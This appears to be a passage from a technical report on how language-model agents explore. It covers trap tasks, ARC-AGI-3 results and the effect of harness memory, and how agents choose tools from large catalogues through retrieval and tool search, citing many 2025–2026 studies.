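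Gemini 3.1 Pro made a different mistake. It explored the artificial data about as well as the simple rule but often chose a candidate it had measured only once, and a single high measurement may be luck. On average, its final choice fell 0.38 short of the best candidate it had measured, compared with 0.23 for the simple rule. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

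## Exploration in tasks of many steps

In a bandit problem, every arm remains available in every round, so an agent that has settled on a bad one can still try another in a single trial. In most real tasks, actions change the situation. A coding agent that rewrites three files around a wrong diagnosis must undo that work before it can properly test another diagnosis, and an agent that spends its whole budget on a non-refundable ticket can't try a different one. An agent may also have to take several unrewarded steps to reach useful information.

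Random exploration rarely reaches outcomes that are many steps away. An agent that takes an unattractive action 10% of the time will try an unattractive arm in a bandit problem about once every ten rounds. But if the best outcome lies behind five unattractive moves in a row, the agent will reach it in only about one attempt in 100,000. In long tasks, an agent therefore has to explore on purpose and remember where it has been. Most models from 2024 to early 2026 did this poorly. By November 2026, the best models scored close to 100% on a benchmark that requires it, and some of the earlier failures came from harnesses that made models forget.

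### Splitting the lost reward

Reward is a poor measure of exploration in such tasks, because a detour that reveals something useful often lowers the reward at the time. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, deal with this by splitting the lost reward in two. Let *R\** be the highest possible reward in an episode, *R* the reward the agent gets, and *R*<sub>known</sub> the reward that a perfect planner would get using only what the agent has seen so far. Then

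$$R^* - R = (R^* - R_{\text{known}}) + (R_{\text{known}} - R)$$

The first term, the exploration gap, is the loss from missing information. The second, the exploitation gap, is the loss from not making the best use of the information at hand.

In their example, the highest possible reward is 15. The agent first earns 9, the best it could do with what it knows, so its whole loss of 6 is an exploration gap. In the next episode it takes a detour and earns only 3, but it discovers a route worth 12. Its total loss doubles to 12, but its exploration gap halves to 3.

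Grams and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 on grids of rooms that contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could collect three balls per episode and kept a record of earlier episodes, and its prompt told it to explore and gather information. These are some of the results, with the gaps in the last episode as shares of the highest possible reward:

| Player | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Share of the map visited |
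|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Random moves | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% |

Only the first three models had a clearly smaller exploration gap than a player who moved at random. Many of the others kept returning to areas where they had found high rewards early on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw much less of the map than o1-mini but collected more points on average (13.1 compared with 11.8), so a ranking by reward would put it ahead.

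A large exploitation gap doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. The agents had instructions to gather information, and doing so accounts for part of o1-mini's gap. The method also needs an algorithm that can work out the best route from what the agent knows. That is feasible for a small grid of rooms, but nobody has such an algorithm for repairing a large program.

### Tasks where early success misleads

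*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. A model could make at most 36 or 48 queries, or up to 60 in one task. Its score was the best result it found as a share of the best possible.

- In HillSearch, each query reveals the height of a hidden curve at one point between 0 and 10. The curve has seven hills with heights of up to 5 and one narrow peak with a height of 20.
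- In TreeSearch, the model explores a tree of 772 nodes and can query only nodes next to those it has already seen. Three of the six branches at the root give good rewards at first but then hardly improve, while the other three start low and climb steadily.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables, with no partial credit.

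The researchers compared the models with search programs a few lines long. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. The one for TreeSearch picks the next node at random but favors nodes whose parent had a high reward. The one for MaxSatSearch tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one variable at a time. With 48 queries, the average scores included these:

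| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

No model beat the simple program on any task. In HillSearch, a run that misses the peak scores about 0.25, so GPT-5, which averaged 0.72, probably found the peak in roughly 60% of its runs.

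Failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B show how a model gets stuck. In HillSearch, it spread out its first six queries and spent the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it followed a poor branch to the end. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few variables at a time. Small changes are a reasonable way to improve most solutions, but here they don't show progress toward meeting the valuable condition until all four of the condition's variables are right. A random setting meets that condition one time in 16, so 48 random settings would have about a 95% chance of including a success.

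The three tasks measure more than one ability. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, was the best of the ten model setups at TreeSearch and the worst at the other two tasks. With a larger query budget, GPT-5's score rose in TreeSearch, from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60, but fell in HillSearch, from 0.85 with 36 to 0.72 with 48. The fall may be due to chance, since some of these averages cover as few as 40 runs. GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so the study is weak evidence about frontier models that reason at length.

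The traps also favor the simple programs. Spreading out 80% of the queries works very well for finding one narrow peak, but if the curve had a single broad hill, most of those queries would be wasted because the agent should start climbing immediately. The experiments show that these models are easy to mislead, but they don't measure how often ordinary tasks would mislead them.

### Why splitting a budget can help

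JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the same budget among two, three or four independent runs and kept the best result. This often helped a great deal, although in principle it can't beat the best possible single run, which could make all the same queries. With four runs of 12 queries each, GPT-5 scored 0.94 in TreeSearch instead of 0.63, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 in HillSearch instead of 0.77.

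The explanation is that the first few queries of a run are often worth more than the last few. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a run with budget *x* succeeds. Splitting the budget into *p* runs helps if

$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

Suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget. If a full run succeeds 30% of the time, a half-length run succeeds 21% of the time, and at least one of two half-length runs succeeds 38% of the time. But if a full run already succeeds 90% of the time, splitting it in two lowers the chance to 87%.

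The paper's text reports gains for every model, but its results include exceptions. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.91 to 0.85 in TreeSearch with two runs, and GPT-5 fell from 0.78 to 0.76 in MaxSatSearch with four runs. These drops are small enough to be chance, but they fit the theory that splitting helps least where the single run is already strong.

A second remedy replaced the history with a summary at regular intervals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in this test, six summaries raised the HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62, and four raised the MaxSatSearch score from 0.45 to 0.66. The summaries contained no new results, but the HillSearch version listed the gaps that the model had not explored and prompted it to consider whether it was stuck. The harness therefore did part of the exploring, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from this and how much from the shorter history.

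### Errors that show in an agent's moves

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures exploration in a way that doesn't require knowing the agent's plan or assuming one best strategy. The agent moves around a grid and sees only its current cell and the directions it can move. Some cells contain tasks with random names such as "D7UX", and some tasks can be completed only after others. The agent wins when it completes the goal task.

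A task is ready when the agent has found it and met its requirements. The frontier is the set of cells that the agent knows it can reach but has not visited. At each step, the state of the map determines where a sensible agent could be heading:

| Situation | Sensible targets | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Frontier cells | Exploration |
| The goal task is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
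| Other tasks are ready, no frontier remains | Ready tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, a frontier remains | Either kind | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule isn't enough when there are several targets, because an agent could walk back and forth forever and always be getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score for the path since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

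$$S = c + e + n$$

Here *c* is the number of independent loops in the path, *e* is the number of times the agent has crossed the same connection between cells after the second crossing, and *n* is the number of visits to the same cell after the second visit. The first two crossings don't count because an efficient explorer of an unknown map may need to go into a dead end and back. When there are several targets, a move that raises *S* is an error unless it makes progress. If an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and goes up, back, down and back again, the last move is its first error because it puts the agent in the middle cell for the third time.

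An error counts as an exploration error if the step called for exploration, as an exploitation error if it called for exploitation, and as both if either was sensible. Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for 0.6%.

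The first correlation is extremely strong, but it doesn't establish that better exploration caused the success. Stronger models tend to be better at many things, including reading the map and keeping track of requirements. The task also guarantees some of the correlation, because an agent can't complete a goal it has never found. Failure may also increase exploration errors, because a stuck agent can keep making them until it runs out of steps, while a successful agent stops at the goal.

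An agent that finds very few tasks has few opportunities to make exploitation errors, so even a weak model can have a low exploitation error rate. The near-zero correlation for exploitation therefore doesn't prove that exploitation is unimportant.

Experiments that change one model's behavior are better evidence of cause. Of four prompts tested with GPT-4.1, the one with an instruction to prioritize exploration led to the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate. In another test, a small program added a list of visited cells, frontier cells and ready tasks to every observation. GPT-4.1 then succeeded in 93% of runs instead of 63%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. But its exploitation error also fell, from 0.160 to 0.044, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

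More exploration errors did not always mean less success. When the tasks had meaningful names from a pasta recipe, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made a third more exploration errors but succeeded just as often, in 25% of 20 runs. With the same names, GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors, and its success rate rose from 15% to 45%.

The added list contained only facts the model had already received, so some of the exploration errors were failures to remember or organize information. An agent that loses track of the frontier will revisit old cells even when it is trying to explore.

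### Hidden rules and missing memories

Memory and exploration are also hard to separate in *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in environments whose rules they had to discover. In one, the agent had 200 steps to turn on all the lights, but switching one light could affect others through hidden logic. In another, it had to repair a Python project in which installing one package could silently remove another. The other two simulated stock trading and a power grid.

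Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall, solved the lights task 44% of the time, compared with 82% for people. It solved the power grid task 30% of the time, slightly more often than people (25%). When Xu and colleagues gave frontier models the rules of the lights task, the models succeeded almost every time, so the difficulty was in discovering the rules rather than using them. After an initial phase, extra steps did little to raise most models' success rates.

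The researchers then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and classified what went wrong:

| Problem | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | 38 | 81% |
| Failure to use earlier information | 27 | 57% |
| Repetition of invalid actions | 13 | 28% |
| Poor planning | 2 | 4% |

The categories overlap, so the 47 runs have 80 labels in total. "Limited exploration" means the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. The labels are the researchers' judgments about what happened, so the table doesn't show that 38 runs would have succeeded with more exploration.

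The harness may have caused some of the memory failures. To save space, it removed the model's reasoning from earlier steps and kept only the actions and results. An agent that had ruled out a theory at step 20 could see at step 60 what it had done, but not why, so it would have to work out its conclusions again or retest the theory.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, made the effect of removing old reasoning much clearer. Its 135 small games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

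*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, covers 160 replays of these two models. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory. In one game, it completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level was easy enough to complete anyway. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake. Early success had kept it committed to a bad theory, much as a lucky first reward keeps a greedy agent choosing a bad arm.

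GPT-5.5 made nearly the opposite mistake. In a game based on reflection, it correctly identified the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on that idea. More exploration could have helped Opus, but GPT-5.5 needed to commit to the idea it already had. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

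*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines commitment within a single decision as the point in a reasoning trace after which the preferred action no longer changes. Agents reached that point about halfway through, after six changes of preference on average, so they did not simply take their first idea. Sentences about reading the situation fell from 68% of the total before commitment to 29% afterwards, while words about checking became almost four times as frequent. The agents may have spent the second half of a trace checking their plan instead of looking for a better one. But the definition works backward from the final choice, so it can't show that the agents were no longer open to other options.

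In July, OpenAI examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the history became too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again at each step.

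OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, which summarizes a long history. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The model's weights had not changed, which means that much of what looked like poor exploration was forgetting. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

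GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games with the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", its score rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% with retained reasoning and compaction.

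The best models now score close to 100% on the benchmark. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize doesn't state the harness used for each score, but its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the result with retained reasoning. Smaller and cheaper recent models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%. Findings about weak exploration may therefore still apply to many agents in use, even though they no longer describe the best models on games of this kind.

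### Few actions, much computation

GPT-6 Astra won these games without exhaustive search. At its highest reasoning effort, with retained reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

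But a count of actions leaves out the search an agent does outside the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its theory of the game as a program and tests plans in it. Editing and running the program does not lower the score, so the agent can simulate many plans and carry out only the one it selects. Astra built similar tools when it could run code, including a maze solver and a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

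Simulation can have a large effect. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with a harness that had it write and test a model of each game, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. But such harnesses also change the memory, prompts and planning. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the overall scores therefore don't show which change helped, and that the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

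Simulating plans is a good way to explore when an agent needs to limit its actions and the rules are simple enough to write down. It suits ARC-AGI-3 unusually well because the games are deterministic, so an agent can learn what an action does in a given state by trying it once. A website that changes overnight or a customer who may not reply is much harder to simulate.

Familiarity with puzzle games may also reduce the need to explore. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares two benchmarks of this kind. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

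This pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single unusual game could be an exception and that broader gains in reasoning remain possible. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but it can still learn what such games are usually like. Like a semantic prior, that knowledge saves actions when the new game resembles the old ones.

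### Long searches and many attempts

Frontier models have also found solutions that no person had worked out for them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The proof is the stronger evidence of exploration, because there was no known proof for the model to follow. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only settle on the first familiar approach.

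A solved problem is weak evidence about how efficiently a model explored. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of finding a proof, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, even if the model settles early on a single approach in every attempt and never reconsiders it. Successful searches are also more likely to become public than failed ones, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the same methods fail.

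Repeated attempts can also make up for weak exploration when an agent writes a program that has a good set of tests, or takes part in a security evaluation on an isolated practice network. In OdysseyArena, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved the light puzzles in 44% of individual runs, but it solved 77% of them at least once in four runs, so starting over made up for some of the exploration it failed to do within a run.

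This is a good way to explore when the user can afford many attempts, but a poor one when attempts are expensive or irreversible, as when an agent sends an email, deletes a database or runs a month-long experiment. To predict how a model will do in such cases, a researcher would need to count every attempt, including the failures, and compare the model with a simple search program given the same total budget. JafariRaviz and colleagues did this for small artificial tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions within each game. Neither covers the long searches in mathematics, software and security that are the strongest evidence in favor of today's models.

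## Choosing from large tool catalogues

An agent that manages a company's cloud servers or office software may have access to thousands of tools. Models choose less accurately from very long lists, and long lists take more computation to process, so developers often have a search program pick out a shortlist first. The model then explores only within that shortlist, so if the right tool was left out, the model can't find it unless it can search again.

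### From a description to a tool call

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search*, a user wants to see the open orders of customer CUST-12345. In the simplest setup, the harness puts the descriptions of all the tools in the prompt. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence about what it does and the arguments it takes. The model writes the name of a tool, "list_open_orders", with the customer's number as the argument, and the harness runs the function and returns the result.

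Until a model has tried a tool, it has only the tool's name and description, not the underlying code. It therefore relies on the same kind of semantic prior that misled models in the clothing bandit.

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to send tool descriptions to a harness. Catalogues get so long partly because it is easy to connect another service.

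### Why long catalogues cause trouble

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to five services, including GitHub and Slack. Together they have 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured how many of Alibaba Cloud's tools fit in a model's context window. Even models with million-token windows had room for only about 600 to 800, and Claude Opus 4.5, with a limit of 200,000 tokens, had room for 125. An agent for a single Alibaba security service needs more than 900.

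The model also has to process the descriptions again at every step. A task of about ten steps with 60 tools used about 930,000 tokens and cost about $1 with Claude Opus 4.5, even with the discount for text the model had already processed. The same task cost nine cents with GPT-5.2. Long lists also slow the model down. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose and fill in a call.

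Accuracy also falls as the catalogue grows. On ToolBench, a public benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time when it saw 15 tools and 78.2% when it saw 640. Its error rate almost tripled, although it still did far better than random choice, which would be right once in 640 tries on average. In another of the team's tests, models failed to call any tool 19% of the time with longer lists and 8% with shorter ones.

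A larger catalogue makes the prompt longer and contains more tools that resemble the right one. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

### Similar tools

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tried to separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of their similarity. The options were skills, which are short descriptions with instructions for tasks such as adding numbers or translating text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to pick the skill that each request called for from artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

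Both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. Their accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower when the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as computing a sum and computing an average. Similarity therefore affects accuracy even when the number of skills stays the same.

It may explain most of the decline in the larger libraries. The 200 skills were divided into 40 categories of five. A model that always found the right category and then guessed within it would be right 20% of the time with all 200 skills, 39% with a random 100 and 61% with a random 50. Li's fitted curves are only slightly higher, at about 20%, 40% to 45% and 70%. The models may therefore have usually found the right category but struggled to distinguish the skills within it.

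Accuracy falls gradually in these curves, although Li describes a sharp drop beyond a critical size. Li's critical sizes, 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini, are the points where accuracy has already halved. Both models date from 2024. The critical size would probably be higher for a catalogue with fewer near-duplicates.

### How retrieval makes a shortlist

A retriever is a search program that ranks tools by how well they match a request, so that the harness can show the model only the top few. One common method turns the request and each tool description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the tools whose embeddings are closest to the request's. This finds a tool described with "remove" when the user writes "delete", but it may miss an unusual product name. Keyword search is better at finding such names because it matches exact words, but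 it may miss synonyms.

Li, Song and colleagues combined the two. Their system ranks the tools once by meaning and once by keywords, then gives each tool the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c + r_1} + \frac{1}{c + r_2}$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are its two ranks and *c* is a constant that keeps the very top ranks from dominating. With *c* = 60, a tool that comes third in both rankings scores 0.032, while a tool that comes first in one and doesn't appear in the other scores 0.016. The model sees the 15 tools with the highest scores.

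The researchers compared this hybrid with two earlier methods on 3,616 of Alibaba's tools, again with Qwen3.6-plus. RAG-MCP searches only by meaning, and ToolLLM uses a retriever trained on ToolBench. The last column is the second divided by the first:

| Retrieval method | Right tool in the shortlist | Right tool chosen | Chosen when in the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
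| RAG-MCP | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| ToolLLM | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

The hybrid was more accurate only because it retrieved the right tool more often. When it did, the model chose that tool slightly less often than with the other methods, probably because the additional requests for which the hybrid found the right tool were harder. Better retrieval could add at most two percentage points to the hybrid's accuracy, while better choices by the model could add about 17. For ToolLLM, more of the loss comes from the retriever.

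ToolLLM's results also show the risk of training a retriever on one catalogue. Its retriever found nearly every right tool on ToolBench but missed more than a fifth at Alibaba. Alibaba's tool names contain many product terms, which favors keyword-based methods such as the hybrid. Other companies might gain less from the hybrid, since its shortlist on ToolBench included the right tool 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for RAG-MCP.

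In a test with 372 tools, showing the model only 15 of them cut the average time per choice from 55.7 to 6.2 seconds and the number of tokens used from 506,000 to 21,000.

### A chance-corrected measure of shortlists

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool even if someone draws it at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, therefore proposed Bits-over-Random, a measure that corrects for chance:

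$$\text{BoR} = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}$$

*P*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains a suitable tool, and *P*<sub>rand</sub> is the expected share for a random list of the same length. If exactly one of *N* tools is right, a random list of *K* tools contains it with probability *K*/*N*. Each additional bit means that the ratio *P*<sub>obs</sub>/*P*<sub>rand</sub> doubles.

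Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, applied the measure to a catalogue of 370 functions. Lists of 50 contained the right function for 90.8% of requests. A random list of 50 would contain it 13.5% of the time, so these lists were 6.7 times better than chance, or 2.7 bits. Lists of varying length gave the model far less to read, with an average of 7.4 functions, and still contained the right one for 90.3% of requests. Chance is about 2% at that length, so these lists were 45 times better than chance, or 5.5 bits.

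A small program trained by reinforcement learning set the length of these adaptive lists. It went down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time and, after each, decided whether to stop or add another. In most of the experiments, its reward was log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*K*) if the final list contained the right tool and zero otherwise, minus a small penalty per step. With 500 tools, a successful list of three earned 7.4 bits before the penalty, while a successful list of 100 earned 2.3. The program generally showed fewer tools when the retriever was good. When keyword search ranked the right tool first for only a third of requests, it showed about 81 of 100 tools on average.

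The measure can give the highest score to a list that is too short. In a test on ToolBench with 50 candidates per request, a list of one tool contained the right one 45.3% of the time and scored 4.5 bits. Lists of five contained it 64.7% of the time and scored 2.7 bits, and lists of twenty contained it 77.3% of the time and scored about 1 bit. The one-tool list scored best but lacked the right tool for more than half of requests, and for most users a missing tool is much worse than a few unnecessary ones.

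The measure is also a poor guide to how well a model chooses. Using Anthropic's example of 58 tools, and assuming four of them suit a given task, *The 99% Success Paradox* calculates that even a perfect retriever scores 1.7 bits when it returns five tools, 0.28 when it returns twenty and zero when it returns all 58. Returning the whole catalogue always scores zero, because a random list of the same length would contain the same tools. The paper connects that zero with agents' tendency to pick the wrong tool, but Qwen3.6-plus chose correctly 92.4% of the time when it was shown the whole catalogue in the test with 15 ToolBench tools.

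### Short lists and the tools they leave out

To test whether shorter lists help a model choose, Repantis, Gawde and their colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists from the 370 functions for 120 requests. The model had to pick exactly one function:

| Shortlist | Right function shown | Chosen when shown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
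| Always five | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose correctly more often from the adaptive lists, at 93.1% compared with 87.1%, but these percentages cover different requests. The fixed lists contained the right function for more of the difficult requests, which lowered their figure. With the adaptive lists' mix of requests, Claude would have chosen correctly from the fixed lists about 90% of the time. Shorter lists therefore probably reduce confusion, but by about half the raw difference. Overall, the fixed lists of five did slightly better, by the equivalent of two requests out of 120.

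On ToolBench, the researchers sorted 600 requests by where the retriever had ranked the right tool. These are the shares for which each kind of list contained it:

| Rank of the right tool | Requests | Always five | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 272 | 100% | 100% |
| 2nd to 5th | 116 | 100% | 74.4% |
| 6th to 20th | 76 | 0% | 16.7% |
| 21st or lower | 136 | 0% | 0.2% |

The fixed list scores zero by definition, because a list of five can't contain the tool ranked sixth. The adaptive lists found the right tool for about 13 of those harder requests but stopped too early on about 30 of the easier ones.

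For more than a third of the requests, then, a model with the fixed list could not have succeeded however much it explored, because the list left out the right tool. Running the agent again doesn't help either if the retriever returns the same list for the same request, as Alibaba's system is designed to do. Independent attempts often made up for a model settling too early in the search tasks with misleading early rewards, but in those tasks every attempt could reach every option.

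A retriever of this kind ranks tools by how suitable their descriptions make them seem, which is a form of believed value. If it doesn't learn from the results of calls, a useful tool with a poor description stays near the bottom of the ranking, like a bandit arm that a greedy player never tries.

Models can complete fewer tasks with a shortlist of tools than with the full catalogue. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested four models on 102 artificial tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a catalogue of 100 tools. With all 100 tools visible, the models completed 83% of the tasks. With the ten best keyword matches, they completed 72%, and with the best five, 61%.

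The first tool a task needs may not resemble the request. To move a dentist appointment, for example, an agent must first search the calendar for the event's ID. Tools that create, update or delete events match the request just as well but are useless or harmful at that point.

Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, completed every task with all 100 tools visible, so a shortlist could make them cheaper to run but not more successful. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed only 48% of the tasks with all 100 visible.

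Success rose to 99% when the harness showed only the tool needed next. The harness found the shortest route to the goal using a list of what each tool requires and produces. It therefore chose each tool itself, and the model only had to fill in the arguments. This works very well when somebody can specify the goal and the effects of every tool in advance, but the model cannot discover useful things a tool does that its specification omits.

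Li, Song and colleagues found the same problem of missing first steps at Alibaba. Setting up a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, requires a virtual network, but a search for "load balancer" may not return the tool that creates the network. With 3,616 tools, a single search returned all the necessary earlier tools for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search again raised the figure to 56.1%, but it still fell to zero for long chains of dependencies. The researchers raised it to 100% by working out the dependencies in advance and automatically adding the missing tools to the shortlist.

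Some requests also contain too little information to search with, such as only a server number. For one set of production requests, the shortlist included the right tool 80.8% of the time. Having a language model rewrite the requests raised this only to 82.4%, but giving that model rules about which kinds of number belong to which products raised it to 99.5%. The model had lacked knowledge of the company's systems, which the agent would have been slow to acquire by exploring more.

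### Tool search in Claude and GPT

Anthropic and OpenAI both let the model search for tools itself. In Anthropic's version, released in November 2025, Claude starts with a search tool (about 500 tokens) and any tools the developer always keeps loaded. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a query, and the system loads the full descriptions of the matching tools, typically three to five. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cuts the tokens in use before work begins from about 77,000 to 8,700.

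In Anthropic's internal tests with large catalogues, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. It removed a little under half of each model's errors, and Opus 4.5 gained fewer percentage points because it had made fewer errors to begin with.

OpenAI added tool search with GPT-5.4. In the company's test of 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, tool search reduced token use by 47% with no change in accuracy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 with native computer use mode*. Accuracy may not have improved because GPT-5.4 could already choose well from a long list, or because OpenAI's test had fewer easily confused tools than Anthropic's. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model in OpenAI's current examples.

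In OpenAI's version, developers can sort functions into groups called namespaces, and the model at first sees only each group's name and description. It then opens the groups that seem relevant. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group and warns that this approach "depends on finding the relevant tool".

Xiaoxiao Li tested a similar two-step choice, where the model first picked a group of skills and then a skill within it. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But some of the errors it prevented were harmless. The groups contained near-synonyms, and a model that chose "Compute Total" when the expected answer was "Calculate Sum" got no credit, even though either skill would have worked.

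Letting the model search for tools gives it back some control over exploration, because it can try another query if the first results look wrong. But to find a better tool, it has to infer that one might exist and write a query that matches its description. An agent that finds an adequate tool on its first search has little reason to look further. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools permanently loaded, and in OpenAI's version of tool search, a tool stays available once the model has found it. Both measures save time and money, but they also make familiar tools easier to use than new ones, which may further discourage exploration.

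### Habitual sequences

Agents also tend to use tools in the same order. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) reports on an agent that made 6,014 tool calls over 322 runs in ScienceWorld, a text environment for simulated science experiments. After the action "go_to", the agent's next action was "look_around" 88.7% of the time.

That pair is especially predictable, so it overstates how regular the agent was in general. Jia and Li also measured the overall uncertainty about the next action. Without knowledge of earlier actions, it was 3.50 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous action reduced it to 2.52 bits, or about six tools, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four.

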